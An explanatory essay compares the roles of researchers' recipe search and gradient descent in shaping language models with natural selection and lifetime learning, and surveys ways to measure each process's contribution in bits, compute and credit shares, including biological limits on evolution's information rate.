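# How much of an AI model is shaped by researchers' search and how much by gradient descent

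## The processes being compared

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and two processes shape it. Gradient descent, an automatic procedure, adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model during training. Researchers decide how to train the model. They try changes, keep those that help, then train a new model and start again. Writers on AI often compare one of these processes with natural selection, which shaped the innate part of the human brain. A well-known argument about the dangers of AI rests on this comparison, but writers disagree about which process corresponds to natural selection.

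### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first.

Improving them takes a score. The usual one, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. In base 2 the unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer: a model that gave the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits on that token, and a model that was certain of it has a loss of zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w, calculus yields the slope of the loss L, meaning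 how fast L would rise if w rose a little, and the procedure moves w the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step uses one batch of text to update every weight in the network. The process then repeats with the next batch, and no person picks the value of any single weight.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every phase of training for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The team first pretrained the model to predict the next token on about 5.5 trillion tokens, drawn largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. Midtraining then used a much smaller body of text, richer in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training.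 Post-training turned a model that continues text into one that answers questions. The team fine-tuned it on example answers, tuned it further on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a checking program or another model scores them, and gradient descent shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The procedure that changes the weights is much the same in every phase, but the data and the score differ.

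All this took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips, with about nine of those days spent on post-training. Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run, which produces the released model. The weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can still often adapt to an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt, without any weights changing. Researchers call this in-context learning.

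The recipe is everything that people fix before and around training: the architecture (how the arithmetic is arranged), the mixture of data, the optimizer (the exact version of gradient descent), the design of rewards, the code, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Much of a recipe can fit in a short file. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that trains and hosts open models, prints the settings for a test model of about a billion weights. The data is 70% educational web text, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. The model has 16 layers, and the peak learning rate is 0.0005. The rest of the file is a few dozen similar lines, but it relies on a large body of training code.

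### One turn of the research loop

The research loop is the cycle in which people revise the recipe. A team usually starts from an existing design, called its baseline. Alibaba's first Qwen models took their architecture from Meta's Llama, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3, so each team inherited the results of thousands of experiments it had not run.

Next, somebody has an idea for a change, and the team tests it with an ablation, a training experiment that alters or removes one part of the recipe and holds the rest constant. The standard ablation in the playbook trains a model of one billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight chips about a day and a half. The team then compares the model's loss and its scores on test questions with those of the baseline. Both matter because loss alone can mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower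 loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, but it is not necessarily more capable. If the change helps, the team adds it to the baseline, and the next change has to improve on that new version.

Hugging Face runs ablations because, in its view, intuition about these systems keeps failing. For example, scientific papers look like ideal training text, yet adding them can make small models worse. Ablations are limited by their small scale. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be dropped, but one that helps needs a longer test before it can be trusted at full size. The company ran such tests on 100 billion tokens for SmolLM3, its three-billion-weight model. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* release post, one change that passed came from an earlier Olmo model. The team stopped applying weight decay, which steadily pulls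 weights towards zero, to the layers that turn tokens into numbers. Training became more stable and performance did not suffer.

The final training run comes next. For SmolLM3 it used 11 trillion tokens, and the team had to start again after the first trillion because of a problem that the small experiments had not exposed.

After the release, researchers repeat the process. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) changed Olmo 3's architecture and kept most other settings the same so that the two models would be comparable. The new seven-billion-weight model reached the old one's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. The researchers also doubled the batch size in midtraining, having learned more about that setting since Olmo 3. They reused the recipe, including the data, but restarted pretraining without the weights that gradient descent had spent weeks adjusting.

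### Natural selection and learning within a lifetime

Living things vary, and some of the variation is heritable. Variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation, and over many generations this process builds eyes, wings and brains. Biologists use "fitness" to mean success in leaving copies of one's genes. New variants arise by mutation and by the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, without regard to what would be useful.

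An animal's genome guides the growth of a brain with some initial wiring and some means of changing it. Experience then alters the connections between neurons. Those changes are lost when the animal dies, and its offspring start from the genome again. Learning is therefore an inner loop that runs inside an outer loop, which sets up each learner and evaluates the result.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built a small simulation of this arrangement. They treated the starting weights of a neural network as its genome, let each network in a population learn a task by gradient descent, and then scored it. The offspring of the best performers inherited their parents' starting weights, with random noise added, rather than the trained weights. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before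 training, but they learned it about ten times faster, in 148 passes through the training data compared with 1,597 for a network without this history. The networks were tiny, and the journal eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete. Still, the experiment illustrates how an outer loop can improve a learner without passing on anything that earlier learners learned.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much of an animal's behaviour the genome supplies ready-made and how much it leaves to learning. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that animals learn fast because their brains are highly structured at birth. But the genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes the genome as a narrow channel between the two loops that only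 a compressed plan can pass through.

Besides passing on their genes, humans pass part of what they learn to the next generation through speech, teaching and writing.

### Two ways to line them up

The comparison involves three processes in AI (the research loop, gradient descent and in-context learning) and, leaving culture aside, two in biology (evolution and learning within a lifetime). Any one-to-one mapping therefore leaves one AI process unmatched, and the two rival mappings differ in which one they leave out.

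The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Training a network differs from teaching a person in several ways. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than any human encounters. A person can pick up a skill from one explanation, while fine-tuning a network takes a large dataset. Networks trained on one new skill sometimes abruptly lose another. Training also ends before the network is used, which has no parallel in a human life. These four differences are less puzzling if training corresponds to evolution, a slow process that compresses a vast amount of experience before the individual's life starts. Buckman also shows mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness,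 just as the change in a weight follows the gradient of the loss.

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) make the same pairing in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, arguing from language. They note that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a span closer to an evolutionary timescale than to a childhood. Their account of the mechanism is weaker. They define evolution as blind variation and selection across a population, then count each step of gradient descent as a small mutation. But a gradient step is computed from the error it is meant to reduce, and it changes a single network. This objection has less force against Buckman's version, which requires only that the average direction of change agree.

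This also has experimental support. In *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained small networks on toy tasks, varying how often the underlying rule changed during training and how reliable the examples in each prompt were. When the rule stayed the same, the networks generally came to store it in their weights. When it kept changing and the examples were reliable, they relied on the prompt. Biologists know the same trade-off. Stable surroundings favour fixed inherited traits, while changeable ones with reliable warning signs favour flexibility. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, grows a protective helmet only when it detects chemical traces of predators. The match was imperfect, because with perfectly reliable examples, networks in one of the two tasks could keep using the prompt even when the rule never changed. In animals, the upkeep of unneeded flexibility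 should be a disadvantage.

So gradient descent can produce a learner, as natural selection did, and this is the strongest point in favor of Buckman's mapping. But the mapping has no biological counterpart for the research loop, through which people had already given those networks an architecture and a learning procedure.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), builds the other mapping around this work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) Byrnes distinguishes an inner algorithm, which does the task, from an outer algorithm, which edits the inner one until it does the task well. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm turns pixels into moves, and the outer one is a learning algorithm that probably includes gradient descent. In human evolution,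 the inner algorithm is the brain's and the outer one is natural selection. Both cases have this two-layer structure, and Byrnes thinks it tempts people to assume much more. His full analogy also requires that the outer algorithm do most of the design, leaving people to figure out how the result works, and that the inner algorithm be the whole intelligent system, with no need for the outer one once it is running.

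Byrnes doubts that all of these features will be in place when AGI arrives, mainly because people invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, and no automated search over a space of algorithms found any of them. In meta-learning research, one learning process adjusts another, but Byrnes reads this work as tuning a few settings inside a design that people wrote. He allowed that exceptions might exist but knew of none that had produced leading results.

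Byrnes also explains why the history should have gone this way. Automated search works best for things that take little computation to run and are too complicated to design by hand. An image classifier runs thousands of times a second, and nobody could write down everything that distinguishes a truck. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind the algorithm are few and simple. People therefore write the learning algorithm, and running it produces the classifier. On this view, the genome corresponds to the code for training a model, a human lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model.

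Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, likewise compares human learning with AI training. He describes evolution as an outer loop acting on learners that start from scratch, take roughly a billion learning steps for each step of the outer loop, and then disappear. The closest equivalent in AI would be a search over architectures and training settings, and Pope argues that developers put comparatively little into such searches.

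| In humans | Buckman's mapping | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers revising the recipe |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Training by gradient descent |
| Left over in AI | The research loop | In-context learning |

Byrnes's mapping leaves out in-context learning, which is easier to place than the piece Buckman's leaves out. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, describe human learning as having two modes, a quick one that infers rules and a slow one that works by trial and error. In-context learning can correspond to the quick mode and gradient descent to the slow one, both inside the inner loop. Byrnes's mapping is also right about what carries over from one round to the next, since a new model inherits a recipe much as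 a child inherits a genome. Some learned content also carries over in a way that looks more like culture than genes, since the post-training data for Olmo 3 included synthetic examples of reasoning. Buckman himself points out a difficulty with his own mapping, which is that the weights of large models already outnumber the letters of human DNA, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn.

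Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 was in some sense a learning algorithm found by an automated search, but he set it aside because it could not keep extending its knowledge indefinitely with its weights fixed. He called his case against systems of that general kind the weakest link in that part of his argument, and it gets weaker as in-context learning improves. People also disagree about how much of the human mind comes from learning within a lifetime. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong why people compare those two processes at all. Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but that another school, in which he counted the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. In that school's view, natural selection also produced much of the mind's content, which makes it more like gradient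 descent, the process that produces a model's content.

Byrnes's mapping is still the better one for asking who sets up the learner. In it, engineers take evolution's place, but Byrnes insists that they don't work as evolution does, because they can understand what they are building. They also get few results to work from. Byrnes guessed that an outer process that waits weeks or months for each result would collect only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a design that people had already supplied. By contrast, the learning algorithm that trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes.

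## Ways to measure how much a process shapes its product

Byrnes's figure in bits counts information gained from results, while the figure in gigabytes counts raw training data. A fair comparison has to apply the same measure to both processes. Four obvious candidates are how far a process narrows the options (selection bits), how much calculation it uses (compute), how much detail it leaves in the product (stored information), and what share of the outcome would disappear if it had never run. These measures can rank the same two processes in opposite orders.

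### Selection bits

If a process starts with N options and leaves n of them, then

selection bits = log₂(N / n)

Picking one of 16 architectures takes 4 bits, because halving 16 options four times leaves one. Bits from independent choices add, so also picking one of 8 learning rates takes 3 more bits, for a total of 7, the same as picking one of 128 combinations. Bits can measure both research, per model generation, and natural selection, per generation of offspring.

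The formula uses only the number of options, though, so picking one of 16 architectures blindly scores the same as picking one carefully. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) accounts for quality by ranking the outcomes. He divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. The second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match or beat scores 19.9 bits, and the worst outcome scores zero because every outcome is at least as good.

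Measuring a process's influence in bits requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and this ranking differs between the processes that shape an AI model. For gradient descent, the ranking is by loss. A research team weighs loss against test scores, speed and cost, and may never write its ranking down. A thousand bits towards a lower loss are therefore not interchangeable with a thousand bits towards a product that people want to use.

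The measure also requires a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome if the process had not acted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) writes this into the formula:

optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

A search's score in bits depends on the baseline, so it means little unless the baseline is stated. Suppose a team searches 1,024 combinations of hyperparameters and picks one of the best four. Compared with a random pick, the team has achieved log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. But few engineers pick at random, and if copying the settings of a published recipe gives an even chance of landing in the top four, the team has achieved only 1 bit. If someone adds another 1,024 combinations at which training always fails, a random pick from the longer list is half as likely to succeed, and the team's score against that baseline rises to 9 bits even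 though it has done nothing more.

A commenter on the 2023 post argued that choosing the default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the number of bits depends on the surroundings as well as on the person.

The difficulty is worse when one process runs inside another. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers wrote the program once, but it had to search afresh in every game. Similarly, people write training code once, and gradient descent then runs on batch after batch. Gradient descent gets credit for nearly all the bits if the baseline is a network with random weights. But if the baseline is a network trained with an ordinary recipe, most of what gradient descent achieves is already expected, and the remaining bits belong to whatever the researchers did differently.

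### Compute and stored information

One reader objected to Yudkowsky's measure because it takes no account of the number of trials. A lucky guess and an exhaustive search get the same score if they reach the same result. Compute fills this gap by measuring effort. The usual estimate for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is now the number of weights, D is the number of tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, this gives about 10²⁴. Experiments and final training runs both use the same chips, so compute is convenient for comparing them. But it leaves out the researchers' own thinking, and an idea that saves a month of calculation may have used none.

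Compute also doesn't measure what the calculation achieved. Training SmolLM3 on its first trillion tokens took a lot of compute, but that run was abandoned and contributed nothing to the released weights. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models and found large differences in efficiency even within a single company. After they allowed for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

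Stored information is the number of bits needed to record what a process put into its product. The size of the model's file sets an upper limit, so a billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 billion bits. Much of that information could be trivia. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, so a model that had memorized 30 million of them would hold about a billion bits and might be no better at anything else.

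A small amount of stored information can also have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with about seven billion weights and trained just 13 added numbers, which occupy 26 bytes (208 bits). Reinforcement learning on these numbers raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning them on example solutions raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model has to absorb every detail of an example solution because nothing indicates which details matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit records whether the attempt succeeded.

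The experiment also shows how much the bit counts can differ. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, one per attempt. The 13 numbers could store at most 208 bits. The researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best, a selection of 2.8 bits. The 208 bits could have such a large effect only because pretraining had already given the model most of what it needed.

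### Bits and leverage

Bits measure how hard an outcome is to hit by chance. How much the outcome changes for each bit selected is a separate quantity, which can be called "leverage". Yudkowsky imagined a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes the opposite point, that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. Choosing between two architectures is one bit, yet it can alter everything the model goes on to learn.

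*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries the neater approach of building leverage into the measure itself, by weighting each outcome by how far its value exceeds that of the worst one. This fails because anybody can add an imaginary catastrophe to the list of outcomes. Even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening, avoiding it then accounts for nearly all the value, and the score for everything else falls towards zero. The post leaves the problem open.

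A toy example shows how bits and leverage can differ. A program answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Before training, it guesses and gets about 500 right. Researchers choose between a reward function that rewards correct answers and one that rewards answers users agree with. Users are wrong about 400 of the questions. A long training run then adjusts the program until it gets the reward on every question.

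| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Reward for agreement | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 500 |
| After training | 600 | 1,000 |

The researchers selected one bit, and training selected 1,000 by settling 1,000 answers that had each been a coin flip. Training also used nearly all the compute and wrote all the stored information. But the researchers' bit has 400 times the leverage of one of training's bits, because reversing it would change 400 answers instead of one.

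The researchers' choice of reward set the direction of training, but training produced the answers. Someone who knew only which reward they had chosen would still have to work out the 1,000 answers.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward in a training run, so that training favored the text people would have liked least. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that affects how close the text stays to natural language. The result was fluent text that the paper calls "maximally bad output". The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A sign has two possible values, and the faulty run needed no more compute than a correct one.

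The choice of reward can also damage a run that has no bugs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which the training score had reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later collapsed. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help, and the paper attributes the problem to the shape of the reward.

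### Dividing the credit

The last measure, the share of the outcome that would be lost without a process, depends on the order in which changes are made, so it doesn't settle who did the work. In the toy example, training the program and replacing the agreement reward with the correctness reward together add 500 correct answers. Changing the reward first adds nothing, and training then adds 500. Training first adds 100, and changing the reward and retraining adds the other 400. The researchers' choice of reward therefore accounts for none of the gain in the first order and four-fifths of it in the second.

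The Shapley value, a standard way to handle this in game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every possible order. Here the choice gets (0 + 400)/2 = 200 answers (40%) and training gets (500 + 100)/2 = 300 (60%). *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to credit language models that work together, lists four conditions that no other rule meets in full. The conditions are that the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, a contributor that never changes anything gets none, and credits add when games are combined.

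The result still depends on the alternative the researchers rejected. If users had been wrong about only 100 questions, the agreement reward would have led to 900 correct answers, and the choice of reward would get 10% of the credit instead of 40%. Yet the researchers would have picked the same reward, and training would have produced the same program.

Credit is even harder to divide for a whole model than for an improvement. Gradient descent has nothing to run on without a recipe, and a recipe without gradient descent leaves a network of random numbers. Removing either one therefore loses 100% of the outcome, and the two losses add up to 200%. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, but it would do so for any two indispensable contributors, however much each had done.

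Biologists have argued over the same problem with genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), the geneticist Lewontin pointed out that if two people lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick is an absurd way to decide who contributed more. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Sober contrasts such cases with gravity and electricity acting on a particle, where physicists can calculate how much each force contributes.

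Measuring both research and gradient descent in bits would not be enough to compare their contributions, because causes that share a unit can still be impossible to compare. *Comparing apples with oranges* (Northcott, 2005) illustrates this with a large and a small lightning bolt that strike together and start a chemical reaction. Their energies are measured in the same unit, but the larger bolt does not deserve more credit, because neither could have started the reaction alone. Northcott argues that the comparison depends on whether at least one cause could have produced some of the effect by itself. Neither a recipe nor gradient descent can produce any of a trained model by itself, so the percentage of the work that each did is undefined.

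The training data is a third indispensable factor. *Who's responsible?* (2019) notes that papers on new learning algorithms tend to credit the new algorithm with all of the improvement over an older algorithm, although the data contributed too. The paper extends the Shapley value to cover both the algorithm and the data.

It is easier to compare the effects of changing two causes than to compare their total contributions. Northcott's example is speech, which needs both a brain and vocal cords. One can compare how much speech is lost to a hoarse throat and to a stroke, but it makes no sense to ask whether the brain or the vocal cords contribute more. For AI, one can similarly ask how much worse a model would be with last year's recipe, or with half the training. An ablation answers this kind of question about one part of a recipe.

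When two factors multiply, taking logarithms also lets their contributions be added, provided that both factors start above zero. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates by extrapolation that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. That is 14.4 doublings from algorithms and 19.9 from compute, so compute supplied 58% of the doublings.

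The share of progress credited to algorithms or compute holds only for the models compared. When Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide credit for improvements in prediction, algorithms got about 41% for the progress from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% for the progress from a 2018 model to GPT-3. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports shares from 25% to 71%, depending on the pair of models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the differences in test scores between models across their whole sample, but 45% among major developers.

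Lewontin's article explains that a factor accounts for differences only to the extent that it varies in the group under study. If every company used an identical recipe, the recipe would explain none of the differences between their models, even though none of the models could exist without it.

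## How much information natural selection put into humans

A species can lose only so many of its young before it dies out, which limits how many bits of information natural selection can supply per generation. Biologists have argued about how large this limit is for more than sixty years, and estimates for recent human evolution differ more than a thousandfold.

### The classic limit

Suppose each pair of parents has 16 offspring on average. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can breed. That narrows the options by a factor of eight, so selection supplies at most log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. For N offspring per pair, the limit is log₂(N/2), which rises slowly with N. A pair would need 2,048 offspring to reach 10 bits.

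The real figure is lower because many deaths are bad luck: a hare that drowns in a flood may have had excellent genes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, allowed for this by estimating roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals, although many of them have more than the four offspring per pair that 1 bit requires. All the genes under selection in a breeding population have to share that 1 bit. If one variant gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, an animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the second variant spreads little.

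The reasoning goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who asked in 1957 how many deaths it takes for a better variant of a gene to replace the old one. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts the result: the number of deaths does not depend on the strength of selection. Weak selection kills fewer animals per generation but needs more generations. In the simplest model, a variant with a small advantage s and frequency p spreads at a rate of s·p(1 − p) per generation, while a fraction s(1 − p) of the population dies for lack of it. Dividing the deaths by the spread leaves 1/p, so s cancels out. Adding up from the starting frequency p₀ until every animal carries the variant gives

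deaths per member of the population = ln(1/p₀)

Without selection, the variant would have had a probability p₀ of taking over, so its success represents log₂(1/p₀) bits. A variant that starts in one animal in 1,000 requires 6.9 deaths per member of the population, spread over many generations, and supplies 10 bits, which is the same quantity in different units.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out this equivalence and used it to calculate a rate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He took the loss of fitness from ongoing replacements to be 0.199 per generation, which is 0.29 bits after dividing by ln 2. He derived the 0.199 from the theoretical principle that evolution keeps such losses to a minimum, not from counts of deaths. For the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when complex animals were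 beginning to diversify, Kimura estimated a total of about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

These calculations measure information in genes, which are a poor guide to how much design an animal displays. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to a 1995 paper of the same name, instead measures information in observable traits. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. The limit is again log₂(N/2), which usually means a few bits per generation for a whole species and a small fraction of a bit for any one organ. It applies only to long-term averages. For example, if moles had lost their eyes through a single genetic switch, their descendants could regain this complex organ in a few generations by flipping it back. Worden concedes that the 1995 mathematics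 was not rigorous.

### The 25-megabyte ceiling

A limit on how fast information arrives might also limit how much a genome can hold, because copying errors keep destroying what selection has built. Yudkowsky tried to calculate that second limit. Mammals make about one error per 100 million bases (the letters of DNA) in each generation. A harmful error stays in the gene pool until some carrier dies or fails to breed because of it. Mild errors spread further first: one that kills a carrier in 10,000 may reach 10,000 people before it claims a life. On average, though, each harmful mutation costs one death. If selection can therefore repair only about one error per genome in each generation, it can protect about 100 million bases. Each base is one of four letters, or 2 bits, so the ceiling is

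10⁸ bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 25 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. In the program, each pair of parents had four children, mating shuffled the genes at random, and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a genome could support grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so copying genes ten times as accurately would support a hundred times as much information. If that held in general, all 3 billion bases could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the post asking readers not to cite the calculation. He still believed in some limit of the older kind, partly because nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

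LessWrong's wiki summarizes the episode and identifies the mistake. Even if removing a mutation requires a death, a single death can remove many mutations at once, because the animals carrying the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If animals carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number varies between individuals by about √M. Eliminating the worse half of the population then lowers the average by about √M. With 10,000 harmful mutations per animal, selection can remove about 100 from the average genome in each generation.

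The same inverse square appears in a mathematical paper unrelated to the blog post, Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. Watkins imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies in a cell. A friend outside catches one released fly and reads its DNA. With an error rate of u per position, the longest message the prisoner can send grows as 1/u² if the flies reproduce sexually, but only as 1/u times the logarithm of the population size if they reproduce asexually. The best code for sexually reproducing flies spreads the message over an extremely long genome, where each position is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

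Human DNA appears to exceed the supposed maximum. Yudkowsky counted a base as meaningful if changing it would lower fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that at least 7% of the human genome roughly meets that definition. At 2 bits per base, this comes to 49 megabytes, almost twice the maximum.

Selection may not have chosen all of those 49 megabytes, a problem the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose a program's author can deliberately set a bit only K times, and most of the program's bits appear at random or follow mechanically from earlier ones. In one sense the program contains K bits of design, yet an engineer reading it might find that almost every bit does something. Aaronson later apologized for misreading the post, because its ceiling depended on copying errors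 and not on the number of generations. Still, the distinction between bits that were chosen and bits that do something is sound, and Yudkowsky gave a biological example. When a gene is accidentally duplicated and the copy changes a little and takes on a new function, the genome gains a whole working gene from only a few selected bits.

Peck and Waxman describe an extreme case in which the best letter at each position of a genome depends on the letters at all the others. The genome has 5 million bases and starts out random. Beneficial mutations spread one after another, and after only about 17 of them, or roughly one per 300,000 bases, changing any single base would do harm. Counting the bases that matter gives 10 million bits, but selection changed almost none of those bases. If the positions did not interact at all, selection would have to correct about three-quarters of them, and the count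 would be a fair measure of how much information selection put in. Real genes interact a great deal, so 49 megabytes measures how much of our DNA matters, and selection may have chosen far less.

### How sex can raise the rate

The shuffling of genes undermines the limit of 1 bit per generation, as it did the 25-megabyte ceiling. The physicist David MacKay argued this in a 1999 paper and in a 2003 textbook chapter on why organisms have sex. In his model, as Worden describes it, each individual has a genome of G positions, each position has a good and a bad value, and fitness is the number of positions with the good value. The population doubles in each generation, and the less fit half dies.

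With G = 10,000, random genomes have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 40 above the mean. When the survivors mate, recombination mixes both parents' genes, so the children differ widely and selection can raise the average by a similar amount again. Asexual offspring are near copies of their parents, so once one lineage has taken over, further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation from mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination.

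MacKay counts 40 extra good positions as 40 bits. Watkins measures how far selection narrows the options, and by that measure the first round gains only about half a bit, because a genome with 50.4% good positions is hardly more unusual than one with 50%. Later rounds gain much more. When all 10,000 positions are good, selection has picked one genome out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 10,000 bits by anyone's count. A large population gets there in a few hundred generations, so selection gains dozens of bits per generation on average, although only half of the offspring die each time.

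Worden calls this model absurd, because fitness does not add up position by position. A protein's function depends on how its whole chain of amino acids folds, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does. At the very least, fitness is a product of many factors, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. This is a serious objection to applying MacKay's √G to real animals, but it is less damaging to the general idea that sex speeds up evolution. When the fitter half survives, only the ranking matters, and multiplying small advantages ranks animals in the same order as adding their logarithms. The more serious problem is strong interactions, where a value that is good in one genome is bad in another.

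Worden also argues from the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises the number of offspring by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% more offspring. Each stage begins in one individual out of 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The whole organ therefore takes 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to make a variant spread faster. But sex allows many variants to spread at the same time, even if it speeds up none of them, because mating can bring together improvements that arose in different families. The example follows only one trait, so it doesn't show how many others could be spreading alongside it.

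Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. If selection makes some outcomes much more probable than they would have been through mutation and chance alone, the population has gained information, and a standard formula converts the difference in probabilities into bits. Their limit is

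information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is now the size of the population. C, the cost of selection, measures in bits how far differences in fitness shift the odds of becoming a parent. If only the fitter half breeds, C is 1 bit. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. The older limits in effect counted C once per generation, while the new one counts it once for every parent. A sexual population of 10,000 in which half the young die could therefore in principle gain 20,000 bits in a generation.

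Selection comes near this maximum only when it is weak at each position. Hledík and colleagues consider a new variant that begins as a single copy. If only its carrier breeds, the variant is certain to take over, and selection gains one bit per unit of cost, the same as the earlier rate. A slight advantage raises the variant's chance of taking over to just above 1/N. This yields less information in total, but up to N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because much of the cost goes into changing the route by which the variant spreads, which leaves no trace in the final population. Kimura and Worden missed the higher yield of weak selection because their calculations ignored random fluctuations.

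The proof covers populations with recombination and interacting genes, and it does not require MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive. Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, where each good value multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection shifted each position only slightly and maintained 0.09 bits there. Across all positions this added up to 88 bits, and it required about 0.001 bits per generation. Having many positions with small effects is biologically plausible, since genetic surveys of large populations find that many traits work this way.

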